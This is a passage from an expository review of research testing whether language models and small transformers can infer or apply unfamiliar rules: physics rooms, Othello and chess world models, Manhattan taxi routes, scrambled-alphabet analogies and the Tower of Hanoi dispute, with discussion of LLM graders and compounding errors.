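In all these tests, the task makes clear that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that cue. Its system, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and tells it to "Explore freely and report what you learn." The model can push, throw and hold objects, and can design measuring devices such as a pendulum. Fourteen rooms each have one altered law, and a fifteenth has ordinary physics. A discovery counts only if the report gives the full law, including when it applies, and the model's experiments support everything it claims.

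GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 per cent of its runs in the altered rooms. The other 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, made none.

In one room, a force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. While holding a blue ball, GPT-6 Astra saw the red ball start moving. It postponed its planned collision test, timed the delay and found that pushing the blue ball restarted the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its planned tests without investigating it. On average, Gemini stopped after 11 of the 100 available turns.

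Even when Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the room might have unusual laws and gave it a clue about the relevant law, it made a discovery in only 28.6 per cent of runs, so failing to notice the anomaly is only part of the problem. Its reports were usually well supported but incomplete. In a room where red balls attract each other, for example, it established that the balls it tested attracted each other but not how the force changed with distance. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because the model still stopped after about 40.

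In the room with ordinary physics, the grader rejected 36 per cent of the reports, either because they claimed a strange law that was not there or because they explained ordinary events without enough evidence. DeepSeek's model concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it after equal pushes. The ball had already been moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

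### What a failure means in each test

A low score in one of these tests could mean that the model chose poor experiments, kept relying on real physics, or could not work out what a law implies. The tests differ in which of these explanations they can rule out.

| Test | Is the law stated? | Who chooses the observations? | Who works out the predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Yes | No observations needed | The model |
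| Zhang | No | The tester | The model |
| DiscoverPhysics | No | The model | The model's program |
| LongChang | No | The model | No scored predictions |

A model can fail in DiscoverPhysics because it chose poor experiments, unlike in Zhang's test, where every model read the same descriptions. Wiemann and colleagues therefore also ran a version that placed the particles at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own experiments than with random ones, so they chose useful experiments at least some of the time. The openly available models did about equally well with both, so they gained little from choosing, and at least part of their trouble was in interpreting the results.

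The models' reliance on real physics explains some of their failures in Aristotle's world. It is a poor explanation for their failures in the world with invisible particles, because real astronomers infer unseen matter from its pull on visible stars. Models relying on real physics could have suggested the same method, but none did.

Only the tests by Pei and colleagues and by Zhang give direct evidence of whether a model can simulate an unfamiliar world. In DiscoverPhysics, a computer runs the program the model submits, so a model could pass without tracing a particle's path itself. When the models had to make the predictions themselves, they did well with a single simple law such as F = mv and worse when one rule had to cover springs, heat, spinning tops and orbits.

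A tester could separate the three faults by presenting the same world in three versions. The tester would state the law and ask for predictions in the first, hide the law but supply informative observations in the second, and let the model choose its own experiments in the third. A model that failed only the third version would have trouble with experiments. A model that failed the first would probably be falling back on real physics if it gave Newtonian answers, such as 22.5 in the F = mv example, and would otherwise be unable to apply the law. None of these studies used all three versions.

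### Language models as graders

All four studies used language models to grade written answers. Pei and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to score each answer on this scale:

- 3 points for working out the main consequence of the new law without falling back on real physics
- 2 points for using the new law but making a significant error
- 1 point for largely ignoring the new law
- 0 points for refusing, calling the premise impossible or giving an irrelevant answer

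The difference between 1 and 2 points separates a return to familiar physics from a slip in applying the new law. The published scores lose this information because they add the three questions together. For example, Huawei's Pangu-Ultra-MoE scored 0.67, or 6 points out of 9, which could mean one significant error on every question or two excellent answers and a refusal.

The scale also has no model answers, so the grader has to solve each problem itself. This is difficult when the question is faulty. Under an inverse-cube law, no circular orbit is stable, because any small disturbance makes the planet drift inwards or outwards. A model that pointed this out would be correct, but could score 0 for calling the premise impossible. In the question about sound in space, the model has to say whether a pilot would see and hear an explosion at the same moment, but it isn't given the speed of sound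 in the new substance. More than one answer is defensible, so the score may depend on which one the grader prefers.

Claude Opus 4.1 was also one of the 18 models, so it graded itself. It then used the scores to write a report on each large model, and it misread at least one score. On a scale for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's false claims, 1.00 meant complete resistance. Llama 3.1 405B scored 1.00, but Claude's report described this as "maximum sycophancy".

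Zhang used two graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and had a human settle their disagreements. Neither grader was consistently better. In the first human-checked round for Aristotle's world, the human sided with OpenAI's grader in 14 of 17 disputes, but for F = mv with Anthropic's in 10 of 12. In Decay World, OpenAI's grader often reported banned words that the models had not used, or flagged words that were not on the list. A simple text search would have been more reliable for checking banned words.

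Wiemann and colleagues gave their grader a description of the right answer for each world. The grader therefore doesn't have to solve the problem itself, but it can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently. One world uses a "fractional" version of the equation that normally determines gravity. The model Qwen3.5 described the force as an inverse-square law with a constant of about 0.16, and its program predicted new paths almost perfectly. The grader gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it missed the fractional equation, so the run failed.

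But in a flat, two-dimensional world like this one, the half-power version of that equation gives an exact inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or 0.159. If the world uses that version, as the close match suggests, Qwen3.5 found the correct force law and lost marks for not naming the equation behind it. LongChang's grader is told to accept any explanation that makes the same predictions, to avoid this mistake.

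LongChang raises a different concern, because its grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the only successful model, GPT-6 Astra, both come from OpenAI. The grader found adequate evidence in 98 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's reports and 38 per cent of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. No other company's model passed 19 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 scored zero, although it identified the correct law in 16.7 per cent of its runs. The grader may have favoured reports written in a familiar style. Claude's reports may also have made more claims, since it explored for 86 turns on average, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 39, and a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a report. Yang and colleagues used no human graders, so their results cannot distinguish the two explanations. It would help to have people regrade a sample of the reports without knowing which model wrote them.

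## Small models trained only on games and routes

Outsiders cannot search a commercial language model's training data, so they can rarely prove that a puzzle is new to the model. They also usually cannot look inside the model to see whether it keeps track of a game board. Some researchers therefore train small models only on game records or driving directions. Because they choose every training example, they can leave out one kind of position and be certain that it is new to the model. They can also read and change the model's activations.

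These models are transformers, nearly all trained to predict the next token. But their tokens stand for squares on a board or turns at a junction, so researchers can't give them a new rule in words and instead test them with unfamiliar positions, opponents and detours.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not the colour of the disc on each.

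Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The games were given only as lists of squares, without a board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, so the copy could not have memorised those games, yet only 0.02 per cent of its predictions were illegal.

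To find out whether the network represented the board, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a fact from a model's activations. Each probe classified a square as empty, black or white. The best probes, which were small two-layer networks, got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so it was reading something the network had learned. The error rate of a simpler linear probe, which only adds up activations with fixed weights, never fell below 20 per cent.

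Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether "mine" means black or white depends on whose turn it is, and a linear probe, which computes a fixed weighted sum, cannot switch between the two. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for "black", "white" and "empty". A probe can fail because the researcher described the board in the wrong terms, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network does not represent the board.

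### Editing the board

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues tested this by changing Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output matched a slightly different board, for example one with a white disc turned black. If the network uses the represented board to predict moves, its predictions should fit the altered board.

The researchers checked as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each illegal move among those predictions and each legal move missing from them. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edits, compared with 2.68 when its activations were left unchanged. The edits worked just as well on boards that legal play could never produce, with an average of 0.06 errors. No training game led to such a board, so the predictions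 could not have come from memorizing which moves usually come next.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results more simply, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. They could also erase a disc this way.

Nanda and colleagues also found that Othello-GPT's internal board does not fully explain its predictions. From about halfway through a game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier stage of processing than the board. By then few squares are empty, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut based on which squares are empty may be enough. But editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without the edit. They suggest that the network combines several methods.

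Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of model on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Their method was meant to avoid weaknesses in the earlier probing studies, and they consider the results more direct evidence that such models learn the board. The original finding evidently does not depend on one network design.

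### Good directions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that Othello-GPT's legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, every column is a legal choice for most of the game, so a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions.

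They propose two stricter tests and illustrate them with taxi routes. Suppose two taxis are heading for the same address. One goes north and then east around a block, and the other goes east and then north. Both reach the same corner, so the same routes are open to them. In the same-state test, the model reads both sets of directions and passes only if it allows the same continuations after each. A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. The different-state test uses directions that lead to different places, and the model should recognise which continuations are possible from one place but not the other.

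Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. One learned shortest routes, another learned shortest routes under simulated traffic, and the third learned random walks. All three gave valid directions for at least 96 per cent of new trips. The table shows the test results in percentages. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

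| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same-state test | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest in traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

A probe could usually recover the taxi's position from the models' activations, but the routes a model allowed from a given place often depended on how the taxi had got there. The model trained on random walks could tell different places apart almost perfectly, but it failed half of the tests that checked whether it allowed the same next moves after two different routes to the same place.

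However, the same-state test is very strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of directions and counted a single disagreement as failure. If those continuations contained 1,000 turns in all, a model whose outputs conflicted on one turn in 1,400 would fail about half the time. A low score could therefore result from rare, scattered errors in a mostly accurate map.

They addressed this possibility by drawing the map that each model's directions implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route made no sense otherwise. The map for the random-walk model contained streets that set off in one direction and led in another, and streets that would have to pass over others. For comparison, they added a single random error to some correct routes, matching the model's rate of invalid routes, and the resulting map was much closer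 to the real Manhattan. This is good evidence that the model's errors were not just scattered slips, although its invalid routes might each have contained several wrong turns.

The practical test made the model handle detours. At each turn, there was a fixed chance that the testers would replace the model's choice with another legal turn, and the model then had to find a new way to the destination. This table shows the percentage of trips with valid directions when the replacement turns were random.

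| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest in traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of trips. About a third of that model's trips failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a trip fail.

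The random-walk model still performed well when the researchers replaced half its turns, even though its map was the one with impossible streets. So an incoherent map does not always make a model fragile. A model trained on random walks covering the whole street network may predict a valid turn at nearly every corner without treating all routes to that corner as equivalent.

Othello-GPT scored 98 per cent on the same-state test and played near-perfect games after any number of replaced moves. A second version, which Li and colleagues trained on games between expert players, scored zero on that test, and only 5 per cent of its games remained legal when the testers replaced one move in ten. Vafa and colleagues conclude that random data reveal more of a world's structure than purposeful data do. But Li and colleagues had about 112,000 expert games to train on, compared with 20 million random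 ones, so the amount of data may explain much of the difference in Othello. The taxi results are harder to explain that way, because the traffic model was trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model and did no better.

### Chess positions left out of training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, controlled the training data to test rules and strategy separately. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights on about 525 million positions from online games, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed every position in which a side had too many pieces of one kind, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only through pawn promotion.

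| Positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

After the change, the model's ability to play legal moves declined much less than its ability to play good ones. The second column overstates the second decline in some rows, because a starting position has several good moves and a puzzle usually has only one. But the model also chose moves outside Stockfish's top ten most of the time on the boards crowded with knights.

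The illegal moves had different causes. All four in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, which cannot move because it shields its own king from attack. On the knight-and-rook boards, White is to move and Black has only a king, so none of White's pieces can be pinned. The model's illegal moves there must break a more basic rule, such as how a piece moves or the ban on landing on a friendly piece.

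Mészáros and colleagues entered the model in tournaments of full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the back row. It came last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. For Horde, the opponents came from a version of Stockfish adapted to such variants. The model had no way of learning that the goal had changed, so its 76 wins in 250 games as Black came from habits that happened to suit the new game, such as capturing pieces.

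The model's rating against people and programs on Lichess was about the same at Chess960 (1571) as at ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for its moves the same way in both games. This makes the model's decline look more like a normal effect of unfamiliarity. The 2026 version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the model's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

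This model receives the whole position in FEN, so it does not have to work out where the pieces are. Its results show that a network can learn rules that carry over to new positions, but not that a network can track the board from a list of moves, as Othello-GPT does.

### Playing to force an illegal move

Random positions and detours may miss a model's worst weaknesses, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for them. They trained 24 chess models, each with 86 million weights, on lists of moves. The models trained on the largest sets of games predicted legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time on ordinary tests.

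An opponent program then played White against each model, making only legal moves. In the strongest attack, the program looked one reply ahead. If s is the game so far, it chose its move a by the formula

a* = argmax_{a legal} max_{b illegal} P(b | s, a)

which picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The attack succeeded if the model ever played an illegal move.

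All 24 models had such failures. A model trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97 per cent of games under this attack and in 67 per cent against random play. One trained on 16 million human games from Lichess looked much safer, with rates of under 40 per cent and 11 per cent.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model's moves were leading games back to familiar positions, so they began new games with random legal moves. The attack succeeded in 67 per cent of games after 10 random moves by each side, 78.5 per cent after 20 and 86 per cent after 30. A model trained on human games can therefore seem to have learned the rules because its games stay close to the ones people play.

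These percentages count games with at least one illegal move, so they are higher than the error rate per move. A model that made one illegal move in 1,000 would make at least one in about 7 per cent of games with 70 replies. Some failures also had little to do with chess, because the training games were at most 150 moves long and many models became extremely unreliable past that length. Still, the strong attack succeeded far more often than random play, so some legal positions were much more likely than others to produce errors.

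### One network with several sets of rules

Games with altered rules raise the question of how one network might hold both the old rules and the new ones. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained small transformers on pairs of games, with 20 million examples of each game. Each model learned both games almost perfectly and largely used the same representation of the board for both.

One variant of Othello changes which discs turn over. Suppose three white discs lie in a row with a black disc at one end, and Black plays at the other end. All three turn black in ordinary Othello, but only the outer two do in the variant. Another variant removes trapped discs from the board and lets players place a disc next to any of their own.

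Chawla and colleagues trained a probe on one game and used it to edit the network's internal representation of the board while the network played the other. These edits worked nearly as well as those from a probe trained on the game being played, so the network had evidently not built a separate representation of the board for each set of rules.

The network still has to tell the games apart, because the same moves can lead to different boards. For ordinary Othello and the variant in which only the outer discs turn over, it does this with a small chain of components in the fourth and fifth of its eight layers. Part of this chain responds mainly to squares whose contents differ between the two games. Chawla and colleagues tested the chain on openings legal in both games, measuring how the network divided probability among next moves legal in only one of them. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello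 received 48 per cent of this probability. Pushing the chain's activations one way raised that share to 68 per cent, and pushing them the other way cut it to 1 per cent.

With the disc-removing variant, by contrast, the network largely stopped representing the board under the less likely rules early in the game. Nearly all games of that variant soon contain a move that is illegal in ordinary Othello, so a long game that is legal under both sets of rules is almost certainly an ordinary one. In such games, a probe recovered the ordinary board with about 99 per cent accuracy and the variant's board with about 67 per cent.

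This is sensible prediction, but it suggests how a familiar rule could override an unfamiliar one inside a network. A language model that reads one sentence about a toroidal board has seen far more ordinary chess and might similarly default to the ordinary rules. The comparison is speculative, because MetaOthello's networks have to infer the rules from the moves, whereas the language model is told about the board.

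In a further experiment, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules of Othello but gave every square a new token. The representations of the two versions had a similarity of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of one set, the similarity rose to 0.98, while random representations reached only 0.68. So a network can learn the same structure under two notations, at least when it has 20 million games in each.

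### Having a board and using it

The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Balogh and Jelasity reach nearly the opposite conclusion about chess models. They tested an attack that chose moves to make the probe decode the board incorrectly. If the models relied on the representation the probe decodes, the attack should have caused many illegal moves, but it was usually less effective at this than random play.

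In the models trained on the largest sets of games to predict the next token, more than 80 per cent of the illegal moves that followed were illegal even on the board that the probe read from their activations. These models resemble the language models that refuted a move in atomic chess and then chose it.

However, their evidence does not show that the network makes no use of its representation of the board. They probed only the last layer, just before the output, and the network might have used the representation in earlier layers, with a copy remaining in the last. A network might also use a correct representation but misapply a rule, for instance by failing to account for a pin. Editing the representation in the middle layers, as Li and colleagues did, would test whether the moves depend on it.

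A model can also use its representation of the board for one task and not another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave trained models new tasks to learn from a few examples. In the simplest version, they randomly assigned 0 or 1 to every possible board and showed a model the labels for some games. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two games that end in the same position, and should usually be able to tell different positions apart.

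The Othello models tended instead to group boards with the same legal next moves. Such boards can differ in many squares, so the models were relying on a summary of the board useful for their original task. Another transformer in the study predicted planets' orbits accurately, but when Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

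This does not contradict the editing experiments, which tested the task that Othello-GPT had learned. But puzzles with altered rules are more like the new tasks. Joining the edges of a chessboard, for example, changes which moves are legal but leaves every piece where it was. A network that could reuse its representation of the board would need only the new rule, whereas a summary of the old legal moves would be of little use.

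### From small models to large ones

Small models trained on sequences can form a representation of a board, which refutes the claim that predicting the next token can never produce one. These results cannot show how often this happens in large language models, where chess records are a small part of the training data. The models trained on human games are probably the better comparison to large language models, since most chess on the internet consists of moves that people chose for a reason. Those models were also the ones that performed poorly with replaced moves in Othello and random openings in chess.

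Larger models do not necessarily follow rules better. The chess model of Mészáros and colleagues is far smaller than a commercial language model, yet it played legal moves on unfamiliar boards much more reliably than GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, did on boards with scattered pieces. However, the two models were tested on different positions, and the small one only plays chess.

Two studies find that larger models can also succeed at a task without being coherent. Vafa and colleagues gave language models clues about where three people were sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged further statements consistently in only 21 per cent of cases. The best of the eight models, a version of Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, was consistent in 53 per cent. All of these models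 date from 2024 or earlier.

Lepori and colleagues found, using word grids, that models can use a representation in one prompt format but not another. Models with 4 to 27 billion weights reliably named a neighbouring word when continuing a list of words from the grid, but struggled when the same list was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. Their activations reflected the grid's structure about equally well in both cases.

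Reasoning models, unlike the small ones, can also keep track of a board in their written reasoning. Lepori and colleagues tested how much this reasoning helps by removing it from two Gemini models. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently scored lower, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes scored substantially higher.

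## Disputes over what a failure or a pass shows

The Gemini results suggest that the same model can look better or worse depending on what the testers allow it to do. Researchers have argued in three cases over whether the model or the test setup was responsible for a result. The most extensive argument concerns letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. These puzzles replace the familiar alphabetical order with a stated one, much as a toroidal board replaces the familiar edges, although they are not spatial.

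### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. If `a b c d` becomes `a b c e`, most people say `i j k l` becomes `i j k m`, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

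Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested that conclusion by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet and including the new order in the prompt. If b and u trade places, for example, b follows t, so replacing the last letter of `q r s t` with the next letter in the new order gives `q r s b`. The other types of puzzle involved adding the next letter, replacing the first letter with the one before it, deleting a repeated letter, replacing a letter that breaks the sequence, and sorting. Some puzzles used symbols in an invented order instead of letters.

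Across all the alphabets, people got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. People did about equally well however many letters had moved. The models did worse with the reordered alphabets and worse still with symbols. GPT-4 nearly always passed the comprehension checks, which asked for the letter before or after a given one in the new order.

Some of the puzzles probably made the models look better than they were. In one sample prompt, b and u have traded places in the alphabet, but the string to change is `i j k l`, which the swap doesn't affect. The answer is `i j k m` in both alphabets, so a model that ignored the new order would pass.

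Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the scrambled puzzles also test counting. They argued that a solver must find a letter's position in the list to see how far it has moved in an unfamiliar order, and that language models count badly. They gave puzzles using a fully shuffled alphabet, which begins x y l k w b f z t n, to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs.

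In one puzzle, `q a h v` becomes `q a h m`, and the model has to change `k w b f` in the same way. Without being told to use code or look at positions, GPT-4 wrote a program to look up the letters' positions and found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17. It then ran more code to move f two places along and correctly answered `k w b t`.

Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code, but got 21.7 per cent right without it. The version with code scored 22.5 per cent when they told it not to run any, so running the code evidently made the difference. Reasoning in words helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. When they asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were, for distances of up to two places, it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time.

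Matching people did not require a high score. In the first version of the reply, which had the same title, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) listed 50 errors by GPT-4 with code on 120 puzzles, so it got 58 per cent right. It solved 53 of the 60 puzzles that involved moving the first or last letter or deleting a repeated one, but only 6 of the 20 sorting puzzles and none of the 20 that required replacing a letter that broke the sequence.

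Many of those wrong answers were defensible. In one sorting puzzle, `x k l y w` becomes `x y l k w`, and the intended answer for `h r q a j` is `j r q a h`, which puts the letters in the order of the new alphabet. But the example also fits a rule of swapping the second and fourth letters, which gives `h a q r j`. Of GPT-4's 20 wrong answers on the sequence-repair puzzles, 16 followed a valid alternative rule. Lewis and Mitchell had found that people followed an alternative rule in 39 per cent of the errors examined, compared with 22 per cent for GPT-4 without code.

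### Did the puzzles require counting?

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the counting explanation. They argued that one can see which letter follows b in a new alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter, and that the alphabet was changed to test this general idea of "the next one". They also noted that code had helped least with sorting and repairing sequences, where numbers are less useful.

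The counting explanation fits some of the puzzles better than others. In the simple puzzles that Lewis and Mitchell used, letters move one place at a time, and GPT-4 could name the next letter almost every time. Half of the puzzles that Webb and colleagues used involved steps of two places, so a solver had to work out the size of the step. When these puzzles required extending a sequence, GPT-4 got nine of ten wrong, even with code available, because it assumed the step was one place instead of using the code to measure it. Still, naming the next letter is a different task from noticing that one given letter comes just after another, so GPT-4 could do well on the first and have trouble with the second.

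The results on a different puzzle in the follow-up study are harder to explain by counting. The solver had to find the pattern in a three-by-three grid of digits and fill in the missing one. GPT-4 got 81 per cent right when the gap was in the bottom right corner, as in the original test, and 48 per cent when it could be anywhere. People scored 72 and 77 per cent respectively. GPT-4 had apparently understood the format, since it located the gap correctly in all nine positions in a simple check. A gap in the last place lets a model answer by continuing the text, which may be why GPT-4's score fell so much when the gap moved.

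But replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4, which scored 79 per cent. The follow-up also found that people were less robust on harder letter puzzles. When the second string differed from the first in one more way, such as being longer or in reverse order, people's overall score fell to 36 per cent and GPT-4's to 27. The large human advantage therefore applies mainly to the simplest puzzles.

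Newer models have produced different results. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the same six types of puzzle to five models in November 2026. They used one scrambled alphabet and 600 puzzles for each step size, and they mention no code tool. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
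|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

In the study by Webb and colleagues, people scored 51.5 per cent on the puzzles with steps of two places. Four of the five models now exceed that, so GPT-4's failure did not show a permanent limit of language models. The weaker models still have trouble with sequence repair. Qwen solved 3 per cent of the sequence-repair puzzles with steps of two places, and GLM solved 7 per cent.

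GPT-5.4's score could partly reflect contamination, since Webb and colleagues had put their puzzles online. They had the same worry about GPT-4, so they made a second alphabet, and GPT-4 scored about the same on it with code. Long and colleagues recommend trying other alphabets too. Until someone does, the high scores are good evidence that a model can solve these puzzles, but weaker evidence that it could solve them in an unpublished alphabet.

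### Towers, boats and output limits

The second dispute concerns puzzles with ordinary rules. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models collapsed on four puzzles as the puzzles grew:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
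- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line trade places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving the top ones.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, using a program to check every move. Accuracy fell to nearly zero past a certain puzzle size, which depended on the model and the type of puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18 per cent of its attempts at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but in almost none with nine. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

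Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the models' failures on the experiment's design. Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but the original study also tested six or more and marked the models wrong for not solving those puzzles.

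This objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version of their paper. But it does not explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs with a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles on the web. But the three-pair version retells a medieval riddle about three jealous husbands and their wives, so rarity does not explain failure there well, unless the new characters made the riddle hard to recognize.

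Lawsen's objection about output limits was only partly right. At about ten tokens per move, the full solution takes 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they could not have listed the moves for 13 disks, and the revised paper leaves out everything above 12. But the full solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, well within the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) limited its own Tower of Hanoi test to eight disks or fewer to avoid this objection.

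Lawsen accepts that most models failed well below the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early can't explain a wrong move in the middle of a list, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all of the few attempts succeeded. This shows that the models had learned the method, which is unsurprising because many textbooks include programs for Tower of Hanoi. A model could reproduce one from memory without being able to carry out its steps.

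Both sides have evidence that the models did not fail mainly because they didn't know the method. Shojaee and colleagues put the full method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They got the same result with Checker Jumping, which is less well known. They took this as a sign of a deeper failure to follow logical steps. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the models follow the method but occasionally make a mistake, and one mistake ruins a long solution.

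### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. The probability that it completes n steps without an error is then

P(all correct) = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes ten steps without error 82 per cent of the time and twenty steps 67 per cent of the time. If a familiar task takes ten steps and the version with a changed rule takes twenty, the score falls by 15 percentage points although the model is no worse at any step. A gap of this size between the default and counterfactual versions can therefore appear without any recitation.

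The effect is large in Tower of Hanoi because each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table shows how often a model would solve the puzzle at two levels of reliability.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |

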